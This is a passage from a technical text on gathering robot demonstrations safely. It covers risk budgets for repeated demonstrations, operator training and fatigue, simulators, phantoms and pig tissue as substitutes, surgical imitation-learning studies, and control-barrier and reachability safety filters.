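A risk budget is defensible when the team itself bears any harm and can repair it. When the harm is irreversible, or falls on a patient or pedestrian who gains nothing from the data, a hard limit is the right choice. But a hard limit only governs what people choose to do, and equipment and people still fail, so the team also needs a figure for the remaining risk.

### The arithmetic of repetition

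If each demonstration has a chance p of causing a serious failure, and the demonstrations are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n demonstrations is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per demonstration | 100 demonstrations | 1,000 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

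If each demonstration carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 demonstrations is about 9.5%. To hold that chance to 1%, the team must either reduce the risk of each demonstration to about 1 in 100,000 or stop after 100. The 9.5% figure assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be, since one badly calibrated camera could cause several. Even then, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the number of demonstrations times the risk of each, which is 10% here.

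The calculation should include only the risk that data collection adds. If the surgeon would have performed the operation anyway, its usual risk does not count against the budget, but any extra risk from an unfamiliar remote-control rig does.

The team can also divide the risk budget unevenly. Suppose it records 900 ordinary demonstrations at a risk of 1 in a million each and 100 recoveries at 90 in a million each. The total risk is at most 0.0009 + 0.009, or just under 1%, and the recoveries account for about nine-tenths of it. That may be justified, because in the earlier example of a tool following a line, one return from a 1 mm offset taught the learner something that no number of flawless runs could.

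Collecting fewer, more informative demonstrations is therefore a safety measure. The Maniformer team had a robot pick up a block that began outside its camera's view, using the nearer hand. When the demonstrators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the trained policy chose the correct hand about half the time, no better than chance. When they first made the robot lean over and look, the policy chose correctly in all 30 trials. Recording more demonstrations of the first kind on a patient would add risk without teaching the learner anything about the choice.

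### Who may demonstrate, and for how long

OSHA allows only qualified employees to work on exposed live parts. They must be able to tell live parts from other parts, determine the voltage and keep the required distance. The employer must also see them demonstrate proficiency. Workers need retraining when new equipment or procedures call for unfamiliar work practices. This presumably applies to a remote-control rig, even for experienced workers. Workers must treat a line as live until someone has disconnected it, followed the full procedure and tested it for voltage. Before each job, the person in charge briefs the crew on the hazards and precautions, and does so again if conditions change significantly.

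OSHA requires at least two employees for many kinds of work above 600 volts, but it exempts routine switching if the employer can show that the site allows one person to do it safely. A team recording demonstrations should not rely on this exemption, because switching with a new rig is hardly routine. A second person reading out the steps might also have noticed that the Arizona technician had skipped one.

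California requires manufacturers of autonomous vehicles to certify each test driver as competent, and to test the vehicles first in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads as closely as practicable. Their permit applications must include a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of these rules on 28 April. The rules govern vehicles driving in autonomous mode, so they do not seem to cover a team that only records a person driving an ordinary car. SAE International's J3018 (2020) gives voluntary guidance on training drivers who sit in a prototype and take over when necessary, but does not cover remote driving. It also describes an update that draws on industry best practice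 for selecting, training and overseeing these drivers.

In medical research, people outside the team also review the plan. In the United States, an institutional review board generally has to approve research on human subjects before it begins. The board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. A separate committee reviews experiments on live animals such as pigs, where researchers are expected to use no more animals than they need. Both committees can use the calculation above to ask why the project needs 1,000 procedures instead of 100.

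None of these rules sets how long a demonstrator should work, and the evidence is thin. *FieldGen* (2025) asserts that remote operators tire and fall into stereotyped movements, but does not measure this. The Maniformer team timed how long operators worked before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions per device. The average was 62 minutes with an ordinary screen and 19 minutes with a virtual-reality headset. The headset average excludes two sessions as outliers, in which discomfort began after three and eight minutes. Including them lowers it to about 16 minutes, and a team setting a safety limit should include them, because people who react that quickly will be on its shifts too. A demonstrator may also become careless before feeling unwell. Blocks of about 40 minutes at a screen or 10 in a headset seem reasonable starting points, with a second demonstrator ready to take over.

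The equipment also affects the operator's strain. In *DexDirect* (2026), operators who moved the robot's arm by hand rated their workload at 2.01 on average, against 3.08 and 3.81 for two remote-control systems. But this method puts the operator beside the robot, and the reason for using a robot near a live conductor is to keep people away from the conductor.

In the Maniformer study, adding 200 ms of delay to a simulated robot doubled the average time to reach a 2 cm target from about 13 to 26 seconds. With 800 ms, it rose to 62 seconds. If risk builds up with time spent near the target, doubling the time doubles p, and the same budget allows half as many demonstrations. Reducing delay below about 100 ms brought little further benefit, so 100 ms is a sensible upper limit to require before a session starts.

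Novice remote operators make more errors than experts and give less stable demonstrations, according to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026). Six of Maniformer's operators went from 180–400 items an hour to 790–1,030 after five to seven weeks of practice. An experienced surgeon is still a novice on a new rig, and should spend those first weeks practicing where a mistake won't harm anyone.

### Stopping, restarting and near misses

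Anyone present should be able to stop a session, but only one named person should be able to restart it. Electrical work follows this pattern. One employee in charge holds the clearance to work on a disconnected line, and nobody may begin reconnecting it until every crew has released its clearance and everyone is clear of the line. Liu and colleagues' robot has a similar safeguard. If the operator keeps pushing towards the wrong switch at the 5 cm boundary, the arm withdraws and stays paused until the operator recalibrates it and explicitly resumes.

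The team also needs to define a near miss in advance, for example as any occasion when the system enters the margin or someone has to intervene to prevent harm. California's safety case must describe how the company will investigate incidents, find root causes and correct them. A collection team can adopt the same steps and also set the number of near misses at which it will stop the project. Suppose the team assumes a failure risk of 1 in 100,000 per demonstration and expects one near miss in a hundred to end in failure. It should then see about one near miss per thousand demonstrations. If those assumptions were right, the probability of three near misses in the first hundred demonstrations would be roughly 0.015%, so if that happens the team should stop and revise the assumptions.

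A near miss may produce the most useful recording of the day, because it can show an expert recovering from a bad state. The team should keep that recording, but someone who does not need the data should decide whether to restart collection.

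## Recording on substitutes or during ordinary work

A team can gather demonstrations without adding much danger by using a substitute system, on which a failure does no serious harm, or by recording experts doing work they would do anyway. On a substitute, the team can set up bad states and repeat them as often as it likes, but the learner also picks up whatever makes the substitute different from the real system. Recordings of ordinary work show the real system, but they contain few recoveries from bad states and often lack something the learner needs, sometimes even the expert's actions.

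| Source | What the team records | What is missing | Risk while recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The exact state and every action, including failures | Realistic contact, soft materials and images | None |
| Physical model | Real robot motion, real images of an imitation | The look and behaviour of the real object | Minor injuries, damaged equipment |
| Cadaver or removed tissue | Real robot motion on real anatomy | Bleeding, breathing, the response of living tissue | Infection, cuts from instruments |
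| Hand-held tool | The tool's path and the view from it | The robot's limits, often the forces | The person is next to the hazard |
| Video of ordinary work | Images of the real task | Actions, forces, anything off camera | None added, if the camera is out of the way |
| Operating log | Commands and measurements from real equipment | What the expert saw, heard or already knew | None added |

The last column covers only the recording. A policy from any of these sources still carries risk when it first controls the real system.

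### Simulators and physical models

A simulator already calculates the position of every object, so it can record the full state exactly. Failures in simulation also cause no harm, so the household-tasks team described earlier could restart from saved moments in failed rollouts. However, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *SurgVIL* that a policy trained in simulation often does worse on a real surgical robot.

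*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes teaching a robot arm an assistant's job on a silicone skin pad, a type of body-part model that surgical researchers call a phantom. The arm had to find the loose end of a surgeon's thread, grip it and pull it tight. One operator recorded 160 demonstrations, totaling less than an hour of motion. In 20 test attempts each, four kinds of policy gripped the thread 50% to 75% of the time. Most failures were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. These occurred in 20% to 35% of attempts even with all 160 demonstrations, and the researchers concluded that the cameras, rather than the amount of data, limited performance. A team would want to discover such a limit on silicone before asking a hospital for more recordings.

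Results on phantoms can also mislead a team about how much data it needs. For SurgVIL, Chen and colleagues trained policies to pick up a surgical needle from a practice pad. Increasing the demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 slightly improved success on the pad but reduced it on pig organs and chicken breast. The extra recordings apparently made the policies more specialised to the pad.

### SRT-H: eighteen thousand demonstrations on pig tissue

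Tissue from dead animals is a closer match. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to perform one phase of gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. In this phase, the surgeon closes two tubes, the cystic duct and the cystic artery, with clips and then cuts them.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings in detail and divides the phase into 17 tasks. The robot first grasps the gallbladder. It then places three clips and makes one cut on each tube, returning to a starting position after each clip or cut. The data come from 34 gallbladders, still attached to the liver, and consist of 13,188 ordinary demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. Together they last about 20 hours, or four to five seconds each on average.

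A gallbladder allows only six clips and two cuts, so 34 of them would have supplied 204 clips and 68 cuts. To record more demonstrations, the team disabled the latch on most clips so that the operator could squeeze one around the tube and take it off again. In most cutting demonstrations, the operator placed the scissors around the tube but did not fully close them. Only the last repetition used a working clip or a real cut. This gave the team about 540 demonstrations per organ, but the researchers had to edit the recorded scissor angle afterwards to simulate the closing motion. The data are therefore least realistic where the scissors close, which is the one step that nobody can undo.

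The demonstrators were two research assistants trained by a surgical resident, and one of them recorded about 94% of the demonstrations. No hospital would let them operate on a patient, so using a substitute widens the choice of demonstrators, but it also meant that this learner mostly copied one person who is not a surgeon. Mistakes in the set-up also did little harm. The wrist cameras sat at inconsistent distances or angles for the first nine organs, and one was upside down, which the team could largely correct in software.

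To record a recovery, the operator deliberately put the robot into a bad state, then showed how to get out of it and finish the task. The *SRT-H* project page gives missed grasps and misaligned grippers as examples. The 5,155 recoveries took less than seven hours of recording. If surgeons needed one such recovery per operation, a team that recorded only ordinary surgery would need more than 5,000 operations to collect as many.

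The team kept the recoveries in separate folders, and this separation became part of the training. The policy has two levels. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the upper level looks at the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body, every three seconds. It outputs three things:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube"
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right"
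- a flag for whether a correction is needed.

The lower level receives the corrective instruction if the flag is on and the task instruction if it is off. It combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and two wrist cameras to predict about two seconds of motion. The robot carries out 20 to 30 steps at a time. During training the flag was on for every recovery and off for every ordinary demonstration, so the lower level learned both behaviours without mixing them. The team also refined the upper level with a version of DAgger.

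The robot completed all 17 tasks on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. Nobody had to correct it, though people loaded the clips and changed the instruments. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. The upper level chose the right task instruction 97% of the time and set the flag correctly 95% of the time, but picked the right correction out of 18 only 70% of the time. Most wrong corrections are presumably harmless, because the upper level looks again three seconds later. In a preliminary comparison, the robot moved more smoothly than an expert surgeon but took about 41% longer.

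Completing all eight operations is a strong result for a robot, but it is weak evidence of safety. A robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing eight in a row. Surgeons injure the bile duct in far fewer than 31% of operations, so showing that a robot does as well would take hundreds or thousands of operations.

### What dead tissue leaves untested

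A removed organ doesn't bleed or move with the patient's breathing, and no smoke, fluid or other organs block the view. The team added red dye to imitate blood, which the policy had never seen, and the policy still performed well. But the dye tests only whether the policy recognises stained tissue. Real bleeding continues until someone stops it, and none of the 17 tasks requires the policy to do so. The wrist cameras are also too big for the small openings used in keyhole surgery, so a robot operating on a patient would lose part of the view that this policy learned from.

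The preparation also made the task easier. A third robot arm and a custom-made rack held the tissue still, and a clamp stopped bile from leaking. Someone had separated the two tubes from the surrounding tissue before recording. The team excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. These exclusions matter most because they remove the cases in which a surgeon is more likely to cut the wrong tube.

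Live animals resemble a patient more closely. According to The Robot Report, STAR, an earlier robot from the same laboratory, operated on a live pig in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan. A study of appendix removal in rabbits, covered in a later section, compares data from cadavers with data from live animals.

### Hand-held tools

A demonstrator can also demonstrate a task without the robot. *Universal Manipulation Interface* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes UMI, a hand-held gripper with a trigger and a small action camera. The person first scans the room for about a minute to make a map, then does the task with the gripper. Software works out the gripper's path from the movement of the room's features in the video and the camera's motion sensor readings. The robot later carries the same camera and fingers in the same arrangement, so its view is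 almost identical to the one recorded in the demonstration.

Compared with a laboratory motion-capture system, the recovered positions were off by 6.1 mm on average and the angles by 3.5°. With two grippers, the error in their positions relative to each other was 10.1 mm. Such errors would seem to rule out precise work, but much of the error can cancel. Suppose the software places the gripper at p̂(t) = p(t) + b, where p(t) is the true position and b is a constant offset. Then

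p̂(t+1) − p̂(t) = p(t+1) − p(t)

and the recorded movement is exactly right. UMI's policies output positions relative to where the gripper is now, so a constant offset does no harm. In a task that involved turning an espresso cup and putting it on its saucer, this version succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. A version that output positions in the robot's fixed coordinates managed five, probably because the team could not align the map with the robot accurately enough.

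Recording by hand is fast and portable. Three people collected 1,400 demonstrations with cups at 30 locations in 12 person-hours, and a policy trained on them succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two new locations. A policy trained only on laboratory recordings failed every attempt at those two locations.

However, the person doesn't know the robot's limits while recording and may make a movement that the robot's joints cannot follow. Chi and colleagues filter out such recordings afterwards. When they moved the cup policy to a different robot arm, it succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and both failures happened because the arm reached a joint limit. *FeasibleCap* (2026) addresses this problem by giving the person guidance about the robot's limits during recording. The original UMI also captures grip force only indirectly, through the bending of its soft fingers. *RUMI* (2026) builds on research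 that includes newer versions of UMI with force, touch and 3D sensing.

The main drawback for hazardous work is that the person has to be beside the hazard, as they do when moving a robot's arm by hand. Even if a worker would do the job by hand anyway, using a 780-gram gripper changes how they do it, and the extra risk counts against the budget.

### Recovering actions from surgical video

Hospitals already record many operations on video, so using the recordings adds no physical risk. But a video doesn't include the commands that moved the instruments. The surgical robot could supply them, though regulation and manufacturers often restrict access to its motion data.

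*SurgiPose* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the instrument's motion from single-camera video. For each frame, the software starts with an estimate of the instrument's position, angle and jaw opening, and uses a 3D model of the instrument to draw what the camera would see. It then adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference between the drawing and the real frame, and uses the result as the starting estimate for the next frame.

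To test this, the researchers recorded a robot lifting imitation tissue 220 times and picking up a needle 224 times. They kept the true motion for comparison and gave the software only the endoscope video. The estimated positions were off by 9.7 mm on average for lifting and 12.0 mm for the needle. The largest part of the lifting error was in depth. On average, the software placed the instrument 6.6 mm too far from the camera. This is plausible with a single camera, since an instrument slightly further away looks only slightly smaller.

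They then trained one policy on the true motion and one on the estimates, and tested each ten times per task. The policy trained on the true motion succeeded ten times at lifting and eight times with the needle, while the one trained on the estimates succeeded seven and six times. With so few attempts, these differences could be chance, but the failures are consistent with the depth error, since the robot sometimes pushed the tissue away instead of lifting it. The researchers suspect that the policy trained on the true motion missed some needles because its demonstrations were nearly all perfect and contained no recoveries from mistakes.

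SurgVIL combines motion estimated from video with accurate motion from phantoms. Chen and colleagues improved the estimates by penalising sudden jumps between frames and correcting the depth. The average error was 6.3 mm for a needle-holding instrument and 9.5 mm for scissors. In training, errors on the video data counted half as much as errors on the phantom data because the actions estimated from video were less reliable.

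| Task and test surface | Change in success rate after adding video |
|---|---|
| Needle, practice pad | −1.7 percentage points |
| Needle, pig liver and gallbladder | +29.2 |
| Needle, chicken breast with fake blood | +14.2 |
| Cutting, gallbladder phantom | +3.3 |
| Cutting, normal pig gallbladder | +41.7 |
| Cutting, abnormal or partly dissected pig gallbladder | +23.3 |

To test whether the improvement came simply from showing the policies real tissue, the researchers kept the same needle videos but set all their actions to zero. In 120 attempts on animal tissue, this added three successes to the phantom-only result, while the rough estimated actions added 20.

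The last row of the table is encouraging because it includes the kind of anatomy that the SRT-H team left out. Policies trained only on phantoms sometimes targeted the wrong tube, and adding video made this happen less often. The researchers acknowledge that success on animal tissue still has a lot of room for improvement. Also, the cutting videos came from the ImitateCholec laboratory recordings, so only the needle task tested video from actual surgery.

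An error of 6 to 12 mm limits what else a team can learn from the videos. The team can still learn relative movements if the error is a constant offset, but it cannot work out a safe distance. If a surgeon's scissors passed 3 mm from a duct, the software might put them 12 mm away, and a team that set its safety margin from this figure would not know how close experts go.

### Checking an action before the robot tries it

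Videos of people are even easier to get than videos of surgical robots, but a person's arm moves differently from a robot's. The robot has to adapt what the video shows, usually by trial and error. In *SafeMimic*, Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) aim to make those trials safer.

Their robot watches a person do a household task once, such as putting an object into a drawer. Software splits the video into segments that each change one thing, and converts the person's movements into movements of the robot. The robot then samples several candidate actions close to the person's. For each one it estimates

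Q(x, u) = I(x) + (1 − I(x)) · E[I(x′)]

where x is the current state, u is the candidate action and x′ is the state that follows. I is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. If the robot is safe now, Q is simply the probability that the action makes it unsafe. A separate neural network estimates this for each type of failure, such as a collision, too much force or a lost grip, and the highest estimate counts. The researchers trained these networks in a simulator, where the robot could collide with things without breaking them.

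The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest Q. If every candidate's Q is above a threshold, it reverses its last movement and tries another route. After 50 such attempts, it returns to the point where it grasped the object and tries a different grip.

In five attempts at each of seven household tasks, a human observer judged 0.6% of the robot's actions unsafe under the full method, compared with 14.2% when it explored without the checks and 13.4% when it copied the person directly. The full method completed each task in at least 40% of attempts, while direct copying never completed one. Policies trained by imitation on the simulated data took unsafe actions 9.5% to 10.8% of the time. The robot could apparently use the simulator to learn what to avoid, but the simulator wasn't good enough for learning how to do the task.

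This is a large improvement for a kitchen but far from enough for an operating theatre. If 0.6% of actions are unsafe and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action in 100 is 45%. The formula also covers only the state immediately after the action, so the car that brakes 24 m from an obstacle would pass although it can no longer stop in time. A slow robot arm has less of this problem because it carries little momentum. The networks work only in situations like those in the simulator. Reversing a movement also does not repair an object the robot has dropped.

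### Operating logs and what the expert knew

Power companies, hospitals and vehicle operators already store commands and measurements from their equipment. Unlike video, these logs can record the expert's exact actions. But the expert may have acted on information the log doesn't contain, and then the learner cannot recover the rule the expert followed, no matter how many entries it gets.

Suppose a log records 100 occasions when the readings at a switch were identical. In 70 of them, the control room had phoned to confirm that the current had another path, and the operator opened the switch. In the other 30, no call had come and the operator waited. If the log doesn't include the calls, a learner that reproduces these frequencies opens the switch 70% of the time, even when no one has called and it should wait. A longer log would only make the 70% estimate more precise.

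With continuous actions, the learner can end up taking an action that no expert would take. A driver might pass an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on what the mirrors show. A learner that minimises squared error but can't see the mirrors steers towards the average of the two, which is straight at the obstacle.

In both examples the data contain a warning, because the expert acted differently in what looks like the same state. The danger is greater when the expert's actions don't vary. If operators go to the switch only after the call, the log shows them opening it every time, and nothing in it suggests that a call was necessary.

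UMI provides some indirect evidence of how much missing information can degrade a policy. Chi and colleagues cropped the recorded images from a 155° view to 69°, about the width of a phone camera. The demonstrations were otherwise the same, but success on the cup task fell from 20 out of 20 to 11. The policy moved jerkily even when the cup was in view. They suspect that the narrow view had often hidden the cup during training, making the demonstrators' choices look arbitrary.

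Before training anything, a team can test for missing information by showing a second expert only what the learner will receive and asking for the next action. If that expert can't decide, or confidently chooses a different action from the demonstrator's, the recording probably lacks something. The team can then add the missing source, such as the phone line, the patient's scans or the force on the instrument. On a substitute, the team can instead restrict the demonstrator to the learner's view, but it should not do this to a surgeon operating on a patient.

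### Choosing a source

The choice between recording on a substitute and recording during ordinary work depends on how much harm a failure would do on the real system and how far the substitute differs from it in ways that affect the expert's decisions. For example, a silicone pad of the wrong colour is a small mismatch for a policy that uses force measurements but a large one for a policy that uses images.

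| | Small mismatch | Large mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| **The team can repair the harm** | Record mostly on the substitute, then a little on the real system | Record on the real system, within the risk budget |
| **The harm is irreversible or falls on others** | Record on the substitute, including recoveries | Record ordinary work on the real system, and recoveries on the closest substitute |

The team can estimate the mismatch safely by training a policy on the substitute, running it on recordings of ordinary work, and comparing its actions with the expert's. The policy controls nothing during this test. Large differences are a good reason to reject the substitute. Small differences are weaker evidence in its favor, because a policy can match the recordings closely and still fail when it takes control.

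In the bottom-right cell, each source can supply what the other lacks, since ordinary work shows the real conditions and the substitute shows how to recover. Some steps, such as stopping a bleed that no substitute reproduces well, will still have no adequate source, and the team should leave them to a person until it has one.

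## Safety filters between the demonstrator and the machine

When no substitute reproduces a step well, experts have to demonstrate it on the real system, and they sometimes slip. A safety filter can correct a slip before it reaches the machine. This protects the patient or the equipment, but some of the recorded motion is then no longer the expert's own.

### How a filter checks a command

Suppose an expert steers a tool by remote control near something it must not touch. The filter needs a function h(x) that is positive in safe states and zero at the limit. Here h can be the distance to the object minus the safety margin, so with a margin of 5 cm and a distance of 10 cm, h = 5 cm. Many times a second, the filter repeats four steps:

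1. Read the tool's position and compute h.
2. Predict how fast h would change under the expert's command.
3. Compare that with the fastest decrease allowed at the present h.
4. Pass the command on unchanged if it is within the limit. Otherwise, send the closest command that is.

The limit in step 3 is the control-barrier condition,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a rate constant that the engineer chooses. If the machine can always satisfy this condition, h is a control barrier function. With α = 2 per second, h may shrink by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 m/s, so if the expert commands an approach at 0.30 m/s, the filter cuts it to 0.10. If the expert keeps pushing, the permitted speed falls along with h, to 0.04 m/s at 7 cm from the object and to zero at 5 cm. After one second h is still 0.7 cm, and in theory it never reaches zero.

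A real machine has several joints, so its command u is a list of numbers. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the general form for a machine whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f is what happens without a command and g is the effect of the command. The filter finds the u that solves

minimise ½‖u − u_expert‖² subject to ∇h(x)·[f(x) + g(x)u] + αh(x) ≥ 0

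where ∇h is the gradient of h, the direction in which h increases fastest. This is a quadratic program, a squared distance to minimise under linear constraints, and computers solve small ones in well under a millisecond. Each further hazard adds one more constraint. Because the program looks for the nearest permitted command, it removes only the unsafe part. An expert who commands 0.30 m/s towards the object and 0.20 m/s sideways gets 0.10 towards it and the full 0.20 sideways.

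The filter has to be the last step before the machine. Some remote-control rigs blend the operator's command with one from an automatic assistant. Two commands that are each safe can average into an unsafe one, for example when one passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore put their filter after the blend. In tests that included ten people using virtual-reality headsets, the filter reduced the time spent violating the safety margin and increased clearance from obstacles.

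The choice of h matters more than the choice of α. A filter that uses distance alone assumes that the machine can change speed almost at once. Take the car from earlier, travelling at 20 m/s with brakes that can slow it by 8 m/s². With h equal to the distance and α = 2 per second, the filter would first act 10 m from the obstacle and then demand 40 m/s², five times what the brakes can deliver. The remedy is to subtract the stopping distance as well:

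h = d − v²/(2a)

Now, at 35 m the filter lets the car hold its speed, at 30 m it requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and at 25 m it requires full braking. At 24 m, h is negative, and no command the car can carry out satisfies the condition.

### Computing the states that are already lost

A car braking in a straight line has a simple formula for its stopping distance. Most systems have no such formula, and reachability analysis computes their unrecoverable states numerically instead. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the calculation as

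V(x) = min{ l(x), maxᵤ V(x′) }

where l is negative inside the failure set and x′ is the state that follows x when the machine takes action u. V(x) is the smallest value that l will ever take if the machine does its best from now on. For the car at 24 m, V is −1 m, because even full braking needs one metre more than there is. Every state with a negative V is either a failure already or unrecoverable.

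V also provides a filter. The expert keeps control as long as V stays above a small threshold in the predicted next state. Otherwise, the machine takes the action with the highest V. This filter interferes less often than a barrier filter, but it is more abrupt for the expert because it acts at the last moment and replaces the whole command.

To find V, a computer starts with V = l and applies the equation to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing. This works when a few numbers describe the state, but not when the state is drawn from images. Nakamura and colleagues described one scene with 544 numbers, and a grid with only two values for each number would need about 10¹⁶⁴ points. They instead approximated V with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and checked the result on a simulated car simple enough to solve exactly. The approximation was good but imperfect.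 From 250 starting states in which the exact controller could avoid the obstacle, a filter given the car's true state succeeded in 246, and one given only images and the car's heading succeeded in 240, a failure rate of 4%.

### Hazards that are hard to write as distances

An engineer cannot use a simple distance to determine when an open bag of sweets is about to spill. For such hazards, Nakamura and colleagues built a "latent safety filter" with three learned parts. A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how it changes after each action. A classifier, trained on images that people have labelled, recognises latent states in which a failure has occurred. The third part approximates V by trying out actions inside the world model, where spills do no harm.

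In a simulated task, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. During one bad attempt, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

The real-world test used a robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. Without the filter, the sweets spilled when an operator, working by remote control, gripped the bag's closed end and pulled up sharply. The filter blocked the sharp pull, slowed a side-to-side movement and did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end. The researchers didn't count successes in this part, so it shows only that the idea can work. When the same filter supervised a badly trained policy, spills fell from 11 of 15 runs to 4, and in three of those four a single sweet fell out.

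The world model can predict spills only if its training data includes some. In 150 of its 1,300 recordings, the operator spilled the sweets on purpose. A surgical team cannot injure patients' bile ducts to collect such data, so it would have to cause those failures on substitute tissue. It is uncertain whether the filter would then work on a patient. The Skittles filter worked on bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation has no formal assurance, because errors in all three learned parts can combine.

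### Pressing the right switch

The barrier filter is easier to check when safety only requires keeping a distance. The most detailed example near electrical equipment is the humanoid robot of Liu and colleagues, which had to press one switch without touching the one next to it. Before each series of attempts, the robot's head camera measures the scene, and software fits boxes around the switches and the walls. The operator selects a target, and the software removes the target's box so that the tool can reach it. The tool has to stay at least 5 cm from the three remaining boxes.

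Fifty times a second, the filter checks all eight corners of the tool against each box, both where the arm is and where its last command would put it. That gives 48 constraints, and the arm's joint limits add 28. Each cycle can reduce h by at most 35%, which corresponds to an α of about 17.5 per second. A tool approaching at 0.30 m/s would therefore keep its full speed until it was 6.7 cm from the wrong switch. If the quadratic program isn't solved in time, the arm holds still for that cycle. The software also recalculates the constraints at the pose the command would produce, and tries a half, a quarter or an eighth of the movement if the full one fails.

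The real robot never set off the wrong switch in 12 rounds. This was a fair test of the filter because the operator deliberately steered towards that switch in every round. The operator failed to work the target in two rounds, both after changing targets, apparently because the arm could not reach the new target from where the robot stood. The filter changed 27% of the commands when the robot stood closer to the wall and 8% at the other position.

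All nine simulated runs were safe with the filter, compared with five of nine without it. These counts don't estimate how often operators fail, because two of the three command sequences were designed to cause trouble. The runs are more useful for showing which constraints matter when a robot presses a button with its finger. When the filter allowed any part of the hand to touch the target, the middle finger pressed against the button's guard in three runs. Three runs never finished when the filter didn't restrict the finger's direction of motion.

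The switches carried no current, and Liu and colleagues did not train a policy. Their study supports the claim that a filter can make remote operation safer, but it provides no evidence about what a policy would learn from the recordings.

### The command or the movement

When a filter changes a command, the recording can contain two different actions for the same moment. In the first example, the expert commanded 0.30 m/s and the tool moved at 0.10 m/s. The team has to decide which action the learner should copy.

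If the learner copies the commands, it learns to approach at 0.30 m/s and depends on the filter to slow it down. The commands preserve what the expert was trying to do, and with the same filter running, the learner should behave much as the expert did. Without the filter, it repeats every mistake the filter caught. The commands also don't match the recorded motion, since a tool moving at 0.30 m/s would have covered three times the recorded distance.

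If the learner copies the executed movements, it learns to slow down near the object, and the recorded actions match what happened next. But its inputs may not show why the tool slowed, because the margin and the boxes exist only in the filter's software. The learner also still needs the filter, because the recorded action at the limit is the fastest one permitted. If its copying errors are as often too fast as too slow, half of its actions there will break the limit.

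Executed movements also don't show what the expert intended. If the filter limits the speed to 0.10 m/s, an expert who chose that speed and one who wanted 0.30 m/s leave the same record, although the first was being careful and the second may have misjudged the distance. The problem is worse when the arm stops. In one of Liu and colleagues' rounds, the tool slid past the edge of a box, the software could no longer compute its constraints, and the arm froze for 61 seconds. Training data made from the executed movements would contain 3,069 examples in which the expert appears to have chosen to wait there.

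In the work by Qiu and colleagues described earlier, an algorithm deliberately pushes the machine towards danger, and the team stores the expert's action because the machine should learn how the expert responds to that error. With a safety filter, the roles may be reversed, with the expert making the error and the filter correcting it.

In an early experiment, reported in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) trained a policy on demonstrations recorded under a filter. In each of three settings, 20 people flew a simulated lunar lander ten times with the filter and ten times without it. The filter was cruder than a quadratic program. Near an obstacle, it replaced the pilot's command with an autopilot's, and elsewhere it blocked any command that pointed against the autopilot's. The autopilot had no information about the task and would have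 hovered in place if left alone. With the filter, 96.0% of flights ended safely, compared with 38.5% without it. In the hardest setting, a narrow passage, people who started without the filter completed no unaided flights.

The filter also changed how people flew. In the open setting, successful flights with the filter took 27 seconds on average, compared with 15.5 without it, and ended at a third of the speed with the lander much closer to upright. A neural network then learned to reproduce the executed actions, meaning the control signals sent to the lander. Even so, the resulting policy hit obstacles in the narrow passage when it flew without the filter. It could get through with the filter, but Broad and colleagues show only examples of successful flights and give no success rate.

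The filter also helped the pilots learn. People who had first practised with it completed 18% of their unaided flights through the passage, compared with none for those who had not. This practice should be done on a simulator, before anyone records demonstrations on a real system.

A team should store the commanded and executed actions at every step, along with h and whether the filter stepped in, because storage is cheap and nobody can reconstruct the command later from the movement alone. The executed action is the better default for training, because it was safe and it produced the states that followed. The team should leave long holds out of the training data. Where the two actions differ a lot, someone should review the recording as a near miss, and a second expert can say what the right command would have been. If the filter changed a quarter of a session's commands, as it did at one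 of the positions Liu and colleagues tested, the demonstrator probably needs more practice or a better position for the robot.

### Policies that have to work under a filter

Since the learner will need a filter anyway, it also has to cope with being corrected, which a policy trained on ordinary recordings often cannot do. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, point out that existing demonstration datasets were recorded without such filters. When a filter pushes the robot aside, the robot enters states that are missing from the policy's training data. On three simulated tasks with a moving object nearby, their policy succeeded 91% of the time without a filter and 4% with a barrier filter.

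Their alternative changes only the robot's speed. The robot brakes along its planned path and continues when the way is clear. Before each short movement, the software checks that the robot could still stop in time, given how far the object might move and the sensors' delay and error. With this method, the success rate was 69% to 72%, depending on whether the rules allowed light contact. Braking cannot help if the obstacle stays on the path.

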